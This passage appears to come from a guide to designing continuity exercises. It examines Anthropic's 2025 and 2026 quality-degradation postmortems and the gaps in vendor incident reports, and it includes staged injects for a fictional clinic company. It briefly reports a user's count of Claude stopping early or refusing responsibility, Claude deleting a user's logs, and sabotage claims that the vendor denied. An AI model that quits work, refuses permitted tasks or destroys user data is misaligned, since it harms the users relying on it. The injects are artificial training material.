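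The word "resolved" is harder to defend. Anthropic released the routing fix on 4 September but completed the rollout to its own platforms and Vertex AI only by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September. The misrouting on Vertex AI also lasted until 16 September. Anthropic had therefore declared the fault over at least a week before the fix reached every customer. The compiler fault was not over either, since the rollback for Opus 3 came three days after the notice. As with Google's early notice of full recovery, "resolved" probably described the vendor's repair rather than the service customers were getting.

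Customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI had another reason to misread the notices, because the list of affected services included only Anthropic's own products. A Bedrock customer could reasonably have concluded that the fault didn't affect Bedrock, although it did slightly. It was also unclear whom to ask. An Anthropic employee wrote on Hacker News that Amazon manages the Bedrock deployments, but when another reader asked how Anthropic's routing fault could then have reached them, nobody in the discussion answered.

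The dates don't always agree. The notice of 29 August reported that the rollback of Opus 4 was still in progress, but the postmortem says the corruption ended for that model on 28 August. The postmortem dates the code that set off the compiler fault to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. It is also dated 17 September but gives 18 September for the end of the Bedrock rollout, so Anthropic either edited the text later or was forecasting. A day's difference hardly matters for an exercise, but it would matter to a customer deciding which of its saved answers to recheck.

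### Which answers were bad

The postmortem would be of limited help to such a customer. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the affected answers were. One reader on Hacker News asked whether the model had become 1% worse or useless, and either would be consistent with the text. Anthropic also didn't say which kinds of task had suffered, apart from the code errors in the corruption fault. Sending requests to the wrong server might have harmed long calculations but not short summaries, or the reverse.

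Anthropic gave the percentages without totals, so outsiders can't calculate how many answers were bad. It gave no percentages for the corruption and compiler faults. One commenter called the missing compiler rate "sneaky". A simpler explanation is that Anthropic couldn't measure the rate because the fault behaved so erratically, but the company didn't say so.

For a business, the most serious gap is that Anthropic gave customers no way to identify their own affected answers. Suppose the clinic company had sent 5,000 requests to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API between 5 and 28 August. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 40 would have gone to the wrong servers, and the company could not have told which. If it had kept logs, it could have narrowed the search by model, route and date. It could also have searched its saved answers for Thai or Chinese characters, which the corruption fault sometimes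 left behind, but misrouted answers had no such mark and differed only in being worse. One reader suggested that Anthropic should label its hardware platforms A, B and C and tell users which one had served them, so that they could spot patterns sooner. That would be easy to do, though Anthropic may have commercial reasons for not revealing how it divides its work among suppliers.

### How outsiders read the postmortem

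Engineers mostly admired Anthropic's report. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detail and noted that Anthropic's reputation for reliable service had suffered. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Clive Chan of OpenAI, who praised the people who found and wrote up the faults. It also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running Claude on three makes of chip was worth the slower development and worse customer experience.

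Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ also quotes, made the sharpest technical criticism: he saw no sign of unit tests, which check one small piece of code automatically every time it changes. The code that Anthropic published for the compiler fault only prints its results for somebody to read, and the promised changes rely on more evaluations of the whole model. The criticism is strong for the compiler fault, because a unit test that compared the approximate method with the exact one might have caught the missing token before release, although the fault's erratic behaviour makes this less than certain. The same test would not have helped with the routing fault, in which requests went to the wrong servers and each server may have been working as intended.

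Customers were less impressed. Kellogg appreciated the detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency". On Hacker News, one subscriber counted 50 incidents on Anthropic's status page in July and 40 in August. Another objected that the company had offered no credits for a month of poorer service, and a third replied that Anthropic's terms almost certainly don't guarantee any level of quality. According to InfoQ, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised on LinkedIn and acknowledged capacity problems in July and August as well. Those problems help explain why so many users had assumed Anthropic was lowering quality to save capacity.

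The angriest response came before the postmortem. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a customer's blog post about the notice of 9 September, demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Anthropic supplied many of the percentages and dates in the postmortem, eight days after the notice. If the notice had included even the 16% figure, customers could have judged whether to recheck their work, and the company would have faced less suspicion.

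Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality tests on live systems and faster debugging tools, but gave no dates. It had already added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explained another decline in quality.

### An inject: billing says the model is broken, and letters says it is fine

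A Hacker News commenter who used Claude Code through a company account on Vertex AI "never noticed any degradation" and thought the figures matched that experience. A colleague with a direct subscription could have had two weeks of degraded responses.

In the exercise, two departments of the clinic company use the same AI model. The billing office connects to the vendor directly and uses the model to put treatment codes on invoices. The patient letters team connects through a cloud company. Two of the six people in billing keep one session open for days, so if it starts on a bad server, they get wrong codes repeatedly. The other four start a new session for each invoice and get some wrong codes too, but so few that they haven't noticed.

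If the duty manager takes the obvious step of telling the two to start a new session, their complaints will probably stop while the scattered errors continue. A quick test may not reveal those errors either. Under the assumptions in the table, between 2 and 10% of invoices from new sessions contain a wrong code, so a test of ten invoices would find no errors between 36 and 82% of the time.

| Field | Entry |
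|---|---|
| Event number | 5 |
| Designated scenario time | Monday, 10:15 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Two emails, five minutes apart |
| From | The head of billing, then the head of patient letters, both played by the simulation cell |
| To | Duty IT manager |
| Message | Billing, 10:15: "EXERCISE ONLY. The AI has been putting wrong treatment codes on invoices since Friday. Two of my six people get it constantly and the others say theirs is fine. Nobody has changed how they use it. Should we stop?" Letters, 10:20: "EXERCISE ONLY. I hear billing wants the AI switched off. We use the same model and it has been perfect all week. Please don't take it away from us because two people can't work it." |
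| Expected participant response | Finds out how each department connects to the model; compares invoices from all six billing staff with the treatment records; decides whether billing stops using the model, checks every code or moves to the cloud company's route; decides whether to hold invoices produced since Friday; leaves the letters team running unless its own work shows errors |
| Exercise objective | Within 60 minutes of the first email, the duty IT manager decides whether billing may keep using the model and what happens to invoices produced since Friday, and informs both departments, in line with the continuity plan |
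| Notes | Ground truth: on Friday the vendor began sending some direct requests to servers set up for spoken dictation, which handle codes badly. A session stays on the server where it starts. The cloud company's servers are unaffected. Labelled assumptions: 10 to 16% of new billing sessions start on a wrong server; 20 to 60% of the invoices from those servers contain a wrong code. The simulation cell picks a value from each range before play. Prepared material: 60 invoices with their treatment records, ten from each member of the billing staff, with errors in the work of the two who complained and at least one error elsewhere. If the manager contacts the vendor, wait 15 minutes and reply: "We are looking into lower quality in a small percentage of requests. Please send us the conversations concerned." The conversations contain patients' names; record whether the manager sends them and who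 approves it. If the manager contacts the cloud company, reply that it has no open incidents, which is true. If billing moves to the cloud company's route, new invoices are correct but the old ones still need checking. If the manager has decided nothing by 11:00, or has only told the two staff to start new sessions, release contingency inject 5a: a patient calls about a bill for an operation she never had, and the invoice came from one of the four staff who had reported no problem. |

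## Anthropic, March and April 2026: a second degradation after promised improvements

In March 2026, programmers again complained that Claude had got worse, this time in Claude Code. On 23 April, Anthropic published an explanation that traced the complaints to three changes in the software between the user and the model. This software controls which instructions and history the model receives with each request.

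The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, but they also reached the Claude Cowork assistant and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building assistants. A company that had built its claims assistant with that kit might have considered itself an API customer and wrongly concluded that it was unaffected.

### Less thinking, lost reasoning, shorter answers

On 4 March Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude's default effort setting from high to medium. The setting controls how much Claude reasons in writing before it answers. More reasoning usually gives better answers but takes longer. Anthropic had set the default to high in February, and some users then waited so long that the program looked frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much less waiting on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change through a message in the program, but most kept the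 new default even after the setting was made easier to find. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March. With every message, Claude Code sends back the conversation so far, including Claude's earlier reasoning, which gives the model a record of why it made each change. Anthropic's servers temporarily store recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, and drop them after a period of inactivity. Resuming an old conversation costs more because the servers must process all of it again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but the program mistakenly kept removing it for the rest of the session.

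If a programmer went to lunch and came back to the same session, Claude would have spent the afternoon with a record of its earlier actions but not its reasons for them. It repeated itself and made odd choices. The shortened conversations also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor, and added an instruction to the system prompt to keep it brief. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic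 withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic didn't name the evaluation behind the 3% figure or say whether it meant percentage points. The figure covers one change that lasted four days, and Anthropic gave no figure for the other two changes. InfoQ (2026) shortened the result to "a 3% quality drop", which sounds like a measure of the whole decline.

### Six good days

| Dates in 2026 | Active changes |
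|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower effort and the caching bug |
| 7 to 10 April | The caching bug |
| 10 to 16 April | None |
| 16 to 20 April | The length limit |

Someone who used the default settings and returned to old sessions would have seen Claude get worse, then worse again, then recover and relapse. By 15 April a sensible manager might have ended any extra checks on its work. The relapse also coincided with the arrival of a new model, Opus 4.7, which was the obvious explanation. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code would not have shown that the length limit was the real cause, because it affected both models.

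Users who had chosen high effort avoided the March change, and those who always started a new session avoided the caching bug. The bug was latent in each session until the user left it idle for an hour, so an exercise that copies it should give each department a different start time.

Customers waited seven weeks for the full explanation, as Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre pointed out to LeadDev. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that executives had first attributed the trouble to changes already listed in the public changelog. Nolan quotes one user who didn't trust that everything was fixed and had found Claude Code "barely usable" for the past couple of days, though by then Anthropic had withdrawn the last of the three changes.

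### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed the caching bug

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests. A test that finishes within minutes cannot trigger a defect that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour. Anthropic's employees also used Claude Code, but many ran a version for testing new features rather than the one customers had.

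Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude's reasoning appears on screen and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

If the bug missed most command-line sessions, it may have affected fewer customers than the complaints suggested, but Anthropic did not say what share of users were affected. It called idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison reported prompting Claude more in old sessions than in new ones.

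Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the related code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was bad, and it didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

### Whether the September promises failed

In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its live systems. The April 2026 report doesn't mention either, so outsiders can judge these measures only by what went wrong afterwards.

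There is a good case that the promised improvements failed. Anthropic again found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations again didn't reproduce the problem at first. The length limit is the clearest example, because Anthropic didn't run an evaluation that could detect the harm until after the release.

In Anthropic's defence, the 2025 faults were in the serving layer, the servers and chips that run the models. A quality test sent straight to the model would bypass Claude Code, so it could not detect that Claude Code was deleting the model's reasoning. Anthropic also wrote that it could "immediately confirm" that the serving layer was unaffected, whereas in 2025 finding the faults there took weeks. The promised tests may therefore have worked where Anthropic installed them, though the only evidence is its own statement.

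The caching bug looks like a gap in coverage, and the length limit looks like a failure of evaluation. Lowering effort was a deliberate choice, since Anthropic's tests had detected the loss and the company had accepted it in exchange for speed.

Customers could not have drawn these distinctions in advance, and most would have assumed that quality tests on live systems covered the product they used. A promised fix is evidence of what a vendor intends. Customers shouldn't count it as a working control until the vendor has disclosed what it checks, when it started and preferably a fault it has caught. Until then, customers should keep their own checks in place.

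The same caution applies to the promises of April 2026, which again had no completion dates. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version, that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and that it would gradually release changes that might make Claude less capable. It also promised a better code reviewer. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) offers some evidence on that last promise. The team now aims for as little human review as possible without an increase in incidents or withdrawn changes. Claude writes roughly 90% of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Incident counts are a weak guide to quiet degradation, however, because the caching bug would not have been counted until somebody recognised it.

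### An audit from 6,852 session files

On 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic's report, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint that Claude Code was "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Her analysis covered 6,852 session files (the logs that Claude Code saves on a user's computer) and 234,760 tool calls, in which Claude reads or edits a file or runs a command. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* counted more than 2,200 reactions to the complaint.

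A version with the same figures by the developer Ben Vanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, explains that the logs came from Vanik's own work between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis. It counted actions in the logs and compared periods:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
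| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Between 24 March and 1 April, interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. The caching bug began on 26 March, so it could have caused the rise, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

The audit also estimated how much Claude was reasoning from the length of the coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. Where the reasoning text was visible, its length and the signature's length had a correlation of 0.97. By this measure, typical reasoning had shrunk by about 67% by late February. Claude Code then began to hide the reasoning, and the audit linked the drop in quality to that change.

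Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. Cherny said two changes could have reduced the reasoning itself: a setting introduced on 9 February that let the model adjust the length of its reasoning, and the lower default effort. Cherny didn't mention the caching bug, so customers again received an incomplete official explanation of the cause.

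Nobody has confirmed that the February setting harmed quality. The decline in Vanik's figures starts in mid-February, before the earliest change in Anthropic's report, so either that report is incomplete or something else changed. Vanik's usage did change, from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to ten or more across ten projects in March. There is also much less data for the good period, whose percentages imply about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each later period.

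One of the most striking figures is even weaker evidence, because Vanik built the script that produced it in response to the behaviour it counts. The script caught Claude stopping early or refusing responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet. The total of 173 also doesn't match the daily counts, which add up to 176, or the categories, which add up to 149. The audit is good evidence that one heavy user's results got much worse, but it does little to establish why.

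Another customer, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This figure is harder to assess because Nolan repeats it without giving a method or a baseline.

### What a customer can measure

A clinic or an insurer can keep similar counts without any programming by recording how often, per 100 tasks of the same kind, staff correct a draft, repeat a request or give up and do the work themselves. The counting has to start while the service is good, and somebody should copy the logs elsewhere. Vanik lost most of the January logs because Claude had deleted them.

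A weekly test with fixed tasks would help staff tell whether the model has become worse or their work has become harder. They should run the test through the product they normally use, and leave one session idle for more than an hour before finishing the task. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates each version of Claude Code, so a customer can compare a bad week with the latest releases.

Bills can also help users detect faults. In *Two Meters*, paddo (2026) priced ten days of personal Claude Code records and found that text read from the cache made up 67% of the cost for one model. The same method might have exposed the caching bug, which made Claude Code miss the cache repeatedly. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington tool, analyses such records in the user's browser.

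None of this reveals the vendor's settings. Maier (2026) argues in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that a seller can adjust the quality of a hosted model with a control the buyer cannot read. A customer's figures can justify checking more work or asking the vendor a precise question, but they rarely identify the cause.

### Quality complaints after April

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published another full report on a decline in quality by early December 2026, although complaints continued. Maier describes users complaining within a week of Opus 5's release in July that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. In November, MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reported that the company had rejected the sabotage claims but admitted hiding research limits on its Fable 5 model in June. Customers who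 see only the answers may struggle to tell a deliberate limit from a fault.

The status page is little help here. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice of 27 November, concerns requests that failed with errors, although its title could be read as a warning about quality.

### An inject: the vendor announces a fix and the figures agree

Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records a fix that was announced too early. At 18:00 UTC on 16 June, Anthropic posted that it had implemented a fix and was monitoring the results. Fifteen minutes later it was still seeing errors on two models, and about 10% of requests to Opus 4.8 failed until 19:20. The inject below applies the same pattern to a drop in quality, which is harder for customers to see than errors, and adds the April relapse.

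The clinic company uses an AI assistant to summarise patients' telephone calls for doctors. After two bad weeks, the company had a second person check every summary. The figures have been normal for six days, but a new fault began this morning. If 10 to 25% of today's summaries are faulty, a manager who reads five has a 24 to 59% chance of finding nothing wrong. Reading 20 reduces that chance to 0.3 to 12%.

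| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 8 |
| Designated scenario time | Friday, 11:00 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Email, with a chart attached |
| From | The analyst who tracks the assistant, forwarding a notice from the vendor; the simulation cell plays both |
| To | Operations manager |
| Message | "EXERCISE ONLY. Good news from the vendor: 'We have found the causes of the recent quality problems and fixed each of them. We see no ongoing issues.' Our own numbers agree. Corrections went from 3 per 100 summaries to 14 and have been back at 3 for six days. The second check costs us 30 staff hours a day. Can I tell the clinics to stop it at noon?" |
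| Expected participant response | Notices that the chart ends yesterday; has someone compare at least 20 of today's summaries with the calls; asks the vendor what it has released since the fix; decides whether to keep, reduce or end the second check; sets a figure at which full checking would resume |
| Exercise objective | Within 45 minutes of the analyst's email, the operations manager decides whether the second check continues and what evidence would change that decision, and informs all twelve clinics, in line with the continuity plan |
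| Notes | Ground truth: the vendor did fix two faults, the later one six days ago. At 08:00 today it released an instruction that keeps summaries short, and some now omit the caller's medicines, which earlier summaries always listed. The vendor doesn't know. Labelled assumption: 10 to 25% of summaries since 08:00 have this gap. The simulation cell picks a value before play and prepares 40 summaries, with call transcripts, to match. If the manager contacts the vendor, wait 15 minutes and reply: "All fixes are in place. This morning's release makes summaries easier to read." If the manager ends the check without reading any of today's summaries, or has decided nothing by 11:45, release contingency inject 8a: a doctor calls because a summary did not mention that the patient takes a blood thinner. If the manager keeps the check without looking at today's work, release 8b: two clinics report that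 they cannot staff it this afternoon. A manager who reduces the check can still meet the objective by sampling every day and setting a figure for resuming it. Record whether the manager relied on the vendor's notice, the chart or today's summaries. |

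## What the reports leave out, and where to find it

The five failures differ a good deal, but the vendors' accounts have similar gaps. For each account, the table below shows which of the nine things an exercise designer needs are included. It covers everything a vendor published about the failure, including status notices, but not what its staff later told a committee, a court or a newspaper.

"Disclosed" means a designer could use the information without inventing anything. "Partly" means the vendor gave a clue or an incomplete figure. "Cause" is the technical fault, and "decisions" covers who chose what and on what evidence. "Scale" is the number or share of machines, users or requests affected, and "severity" is how badly the service worked for them.

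| | CrowdStrike 2024 | Google Cloud 2025 | OpenAI 2025 | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Detection | Absent | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cause | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Decisions | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Scale | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
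| Severity | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Harm to customers | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Advice to customers | Disclosed | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Promised fixes, with dates | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, Google told customers during its outage that there was no workaround, which counts here as partial advice, though a stricter reader might mark it absent.

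Vendors describe their own systems much better than the effects of failures. Onset and cause account for nine of the thirteen cells marked "disclosed", while no vendor fully disclosed its decisions, the scale of the failure or the harm to customers. Severity is also incomplete in the three cases where the service kept answering. Unlike a crash, a decline in quality has to be measured before anyone can tell how severe it is, and the only such measurement in those cases is the 3% drop that Anthropic found on one evaluation in 2026.

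### Why the gaps arise

Haste is the best-documented reason for omissions. CrowdStrike wrote in July 2024 that a fuller analysis would follow, and OpenAI called its May explanation an early assessment. Hochstein appreciated how quickly Google reported on its June 2025 outage but saw "hard limits" on what anyone can learn so quickly. Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* describes a similar tradeoff at GitHub, which typically publishes very soon and without much detail. Haste doesn't explain every omission, though. CrowdStrike's second report supplied the missing cause but still didn't give the time of detection, which the company had surely established by then.

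Customer privacy is also a documented obstacle to diagnosis. Anthropic's limits on reading users' conversations probably also restricted what it could publish in 2025 about which answers were bad.

Outsiders rarely see company policy given in writing as the reason for leaving out figures, but Microsoft's researchers have given it. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 and hid the actual numbers "due to company policy". They reported that staff needed an average of 1.12 "time units" to bring a generative AI incident under control, against 0.65 for other cloud services. The AI incidents therefore took about 70% longer, but readers can't tell whether a unit is an hour or a day.

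Vendors can't see some of the effects of an incident. CrowdStrike can count sensors that stop reporting, but not the operations a hospital cancels. Even the figures vendors do have may not describe a particular customer. OpenAI warns on its status page that it calculates availability across all subscription tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ. That reports omit facts because vendors can't see them is an inference, but a strong one for harm to customers. It can't explain why reports omit decisions, which vendors know better than anyone.

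Concern about liability might explain those omissions. None of the four vendors has said that its lawyers removed anything, so this too is an inference, though vendors have a clear incentive. The Carrier lawsuit quotes OpenAI's April report as an admission, and Delta's case turns partly on how CrowdStrike released its file. An account of who approved a release, and what they knew, is close to what a plaintiff needs to prove negligence. But a vendor worried only about its reputation would leave out much the same things, so readers can't tell from the gaps which motive applied.

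Security explains fewer of the omissions. CrowdStrike has good reason not to publish every detail of a sensor that attackers would like to disable, but knowing the number of crashed machines would hardly help them. OpenAI's reward weights look more like a trade secret than a security risk.

Detailed reports may be exceptions. In its 2025 postmortem, quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that it didn't "typically share this level of technical detail" but had done so here because of the scope and complexity of the faults.

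### How much vendors usually disclose

Larger collections of incidents suggest that the five cases are unusually well explained. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues searched the web for outages at 32 popular internet services for each month from 2009 to 2015 and read the first 30 results of each search. They found 1,247 news stories and vendor reports on 597 unplanned outages. At least four of the researchers checked the details of each outage. The sources gave a duration for 69% of the outages, a cause for 40% and a repair for only 24%.

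The statistics on causes are weak because 355 outages had no known cause. Among the rest, upgrades were the most common cause, with 54 outages, just ahead of network failures with 52 and software bugs with 51. Upgrades played a part in 9% of all outages if none of the 355 involved one, and in 69% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

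AI vendors explained even less in the early years of their services. For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (2025), Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected everything on the status pages of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a chatbot company, up to August 2024. Of the 537 incidents they analysed, 33 (about 6%) had a postmortem. Anthropic had published none for its API. For 62 incidents, the vendor posted only a notice that the problem was over. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gunawi and colleagues, who studied outages big enough to make the news and accepted a cause from any source. The 2025 counts may also miss reports that vendors posted elsewhere.

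Reports from different vendors are also hard to compare. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, gathered 3,087 public reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's averaged 151 words, Microsoft's 575 and Google's 533. The researchers used AI models to extract information from the reports, but extracted root causes only from Microsoft's 127, by far the smallest set. A designer with a large archive could also use AI models but should check the results, because one older model found the right location in 48% of Amazon's reports, and in 97% after the researchers showed it two worked examples.

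The largest collection is the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), named after the software company that started it. Its 2021 edition held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. A year later Verica counted nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies, so almost all the growth came from more incidents per company. When the database launched, an article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, cautioned that public incident reports aren't necessarily unbiased or complete.

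The VOID's analysts also concluded that the mean time to resolve an incident, a standard industry measure, is unreliable because a few very long incidents distort it. In the 2025 study of AI services, for example, ChatGPT's incidents took 3.64 hours to resolve on average, but half took 1.32 hours or less. The whole distribution is more useful to a designer. About 92% of OpenAI's incidents ended within ten hours, and 6% lasted more than a day.

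The Cyentia Institute notes that the VOID added a severity rating to each incident for its 2022 edition to test whether longer incidents were also worse. The analysts found no correlation, so exercise designers can set a scenario's length and severity independently. The 2024 edition examined automation, which often made incidents worse, according to Techstrong TV's *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024).

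These collections contain little about decisions, which Hochstein regards as the main weakness of public reports. A vendor typically writes that it hadn't taken a precaution that would have prevented the failure. This implies that its engineers were sloppy, without showing why the choice seemed sensible at the time. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, before anyone outside knew the details, Hochstein predicted that people would blame greedy executives and sloppy developers whatever the facts turned out to be.

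Hochstein argued in *The Power of Stories* (2026) that engineers learn more from a well-told incident than from bullet points or trend lines, but warned against oversimplified stories. An exercise also oversimplifies if players can conclude only that somebody at the vendor was careless.

### Failures that nobody published

Gunawi and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because the reports can't include failures that nobody reported. They also warn that popular services attract more headlines and tend to publish more detail. One social media service in their data averaged 23 outages a year, far more than most, largely because it announced them in its own press releases. The researchers left the names of services out of their numerical results, partly so that readers wouldn't punish the most open companies.

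Quiet degradation is especially easy to miss. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that connects customers to several AI vendors, separates loud failures from silent ones. In a silent failure, the software returns a success code and passes every routine health check, but it may have dropped part of the conversation or switched to a cheaper model. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures persist because nothing flags them, whereas monitoring catches loud ones, so they get repaired. It gives only three loud examples and two silent ones, but the explanation is convincing and fits Anthropic's 2025 faults well.

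Suppose a vendor has 50 outages and 50 quiet degradations in a year, and publishes reports on ten outages and one degradation. Someone who studied all eleven reports would conclude that quiet degradations made up 9% of the vendor's failures, when the true share was half. The five cases in the table can't correct this bias. Three are quiet degradations, but they were included only because they suit the subject, and all three became public after many users had complained. A decline that affected only the wording of insurance letters might never have produced a report.

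Internal records avoid the publication problem, but they are selective in other ways. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied at Microsoft, 14.5% involved invalid output from a model. People (engineers or customers) detected 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents in the study, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Part of the difference may be temporary, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Even so, it is quite realistic for a scenario to have customers notice a failure before the vendor's alarms go off.

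*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of them. But the study excludes less severe incidents and assigns an error code to every incident it covers, so failures in which the model returned a normal-looking wrong answer seem to have had little chance of being included.

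Public bug trackers fill a little of this gap. *Ekka* (2026) draws on 90 silent errors that users had reported in vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running AI models. The researchers found them by searching for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage". Because developers had closed 70 of the reports, many include a diagnosis and a fix, which can help exercise writers devise a believable cause. The reports can't show how common silent errors are, because users don't report wrong answers they don't notice.

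Complaints about wrong behaviour seem to make up a larger share of reports as software matures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of user reports on open-source models, found that incorrect results rose from 20.8% of the problems reported with the original Qwen, a Chinese model, to 40.1% with Qwen2.5. This is probably because developers had fixed many of the crashes. Customers who rent a model from a vendor may have different problems from those who run their own.

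Past incidents also can't include combinations of failures that haven't happened yet. The 2025 study of AI services found no link between outages at different vendors and suggested using one vendor as a backup for another. Its data ended in August 2024. Congdon noted that the Google Cloud outage ten months later disrupted both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Designers can use public reports to learn how failures unfold, but not how often each kind occurs. They should choose scenarios based more on which failure would hurt the organisation most and on its own records of near misses.

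### Where to look for each gap

The table ranks other sources for each gap. A source ranks higher if its authors could observe the facts directly and would face consequences for getting them wrong.

| Gap | Try first | Then | Bias of the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset and recovery, as customers felt them | The organisation's own logs | Other customers' status pages; outside measurement firms | Covers one organisation's use |
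| Detection | Testimony and court documents | Saved status notices, which give the latest possible time | Witnesses answer only what somebody asks |
| Cause | The vendor's latest full report | Bug trackers for similar software | The vendor chooses where the story starts |
| Decisions | Testimony and court documents | Journalism based on staff interviews | Each side selects what helps its case |
| Scale | Figures from regulators, where public | Estimates by other companies | Thresholds exclude smaller failures |
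| Severity | Customers' own measurements | Independent evaluators | Heavy users and unhappy ones measure most |
| Harm to customers | Customers' own reports | Court filings, hearings and journalism | Few organisations publish their losses |
| Advice to customers | Accounts of what worked for other customers | Support notices from the vendor | Their systems may differ |
| Whether the vendor kept its promises | Independent evaluators | The vendor's next report | The vendor controls access |

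Status archives are easy to obtain and give exact times, but the vendor decides when an outage officially began. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints on Downdetector rose at about 17:30. OpenAI posted its first notice at 17:56 and declared the problem over at 20:56. The official duration is therefore three hours, which leaves out the first 26 minutes or so.

Availability percentages can be misleading too. OpenAI counts each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. From February 2021 to August 2024 its API had 7,891 minutes of outages, which this weighting reduced to 3,340. The weighting is fair as an average over all customers, but some customers may have had no service at all during a partial outage. Journalists use the same archives, so any weakness in the records carries over into their coverage. Notebookcheck (2026), a technology site, drew on OpenAI's incident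 history for an article on outages in September 2026.

Customers' reports are the best public source on practical consequences, but most come from technology companies, and clinics and insurers rarely publish them. They are also unreliable about the cause. GitLab's review of the Google outage, by Kyrala, gives first-hand evidence that engineers received at least 17 alerts within minutes. But its root-cause entry repeats the early "API endpoints" explanation, which Google later dropped.

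Social media posts are even less reliable, but they show how people describe a failure they don't understand. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) categorizes such posts, separating complete outages from cases where an AI tool loses the context of a conversation and users have to explain everything again. Complaints about lost context would suit an inject based on Anthropic's 2026 caching bug.

Hearings and lawsuits produce facts that vendors would not otherwise disclose. A CrowdStrike executive confirmed only under questioning that the faulty file had gone to all customers at once. But a witness can leave a mistake uncorrected, as happened at the same hearing, and a complaint contains one side's untested allegations. Documents that the company must hand over are better evidence than the complaint, though they may stay sealed or become public only years later.

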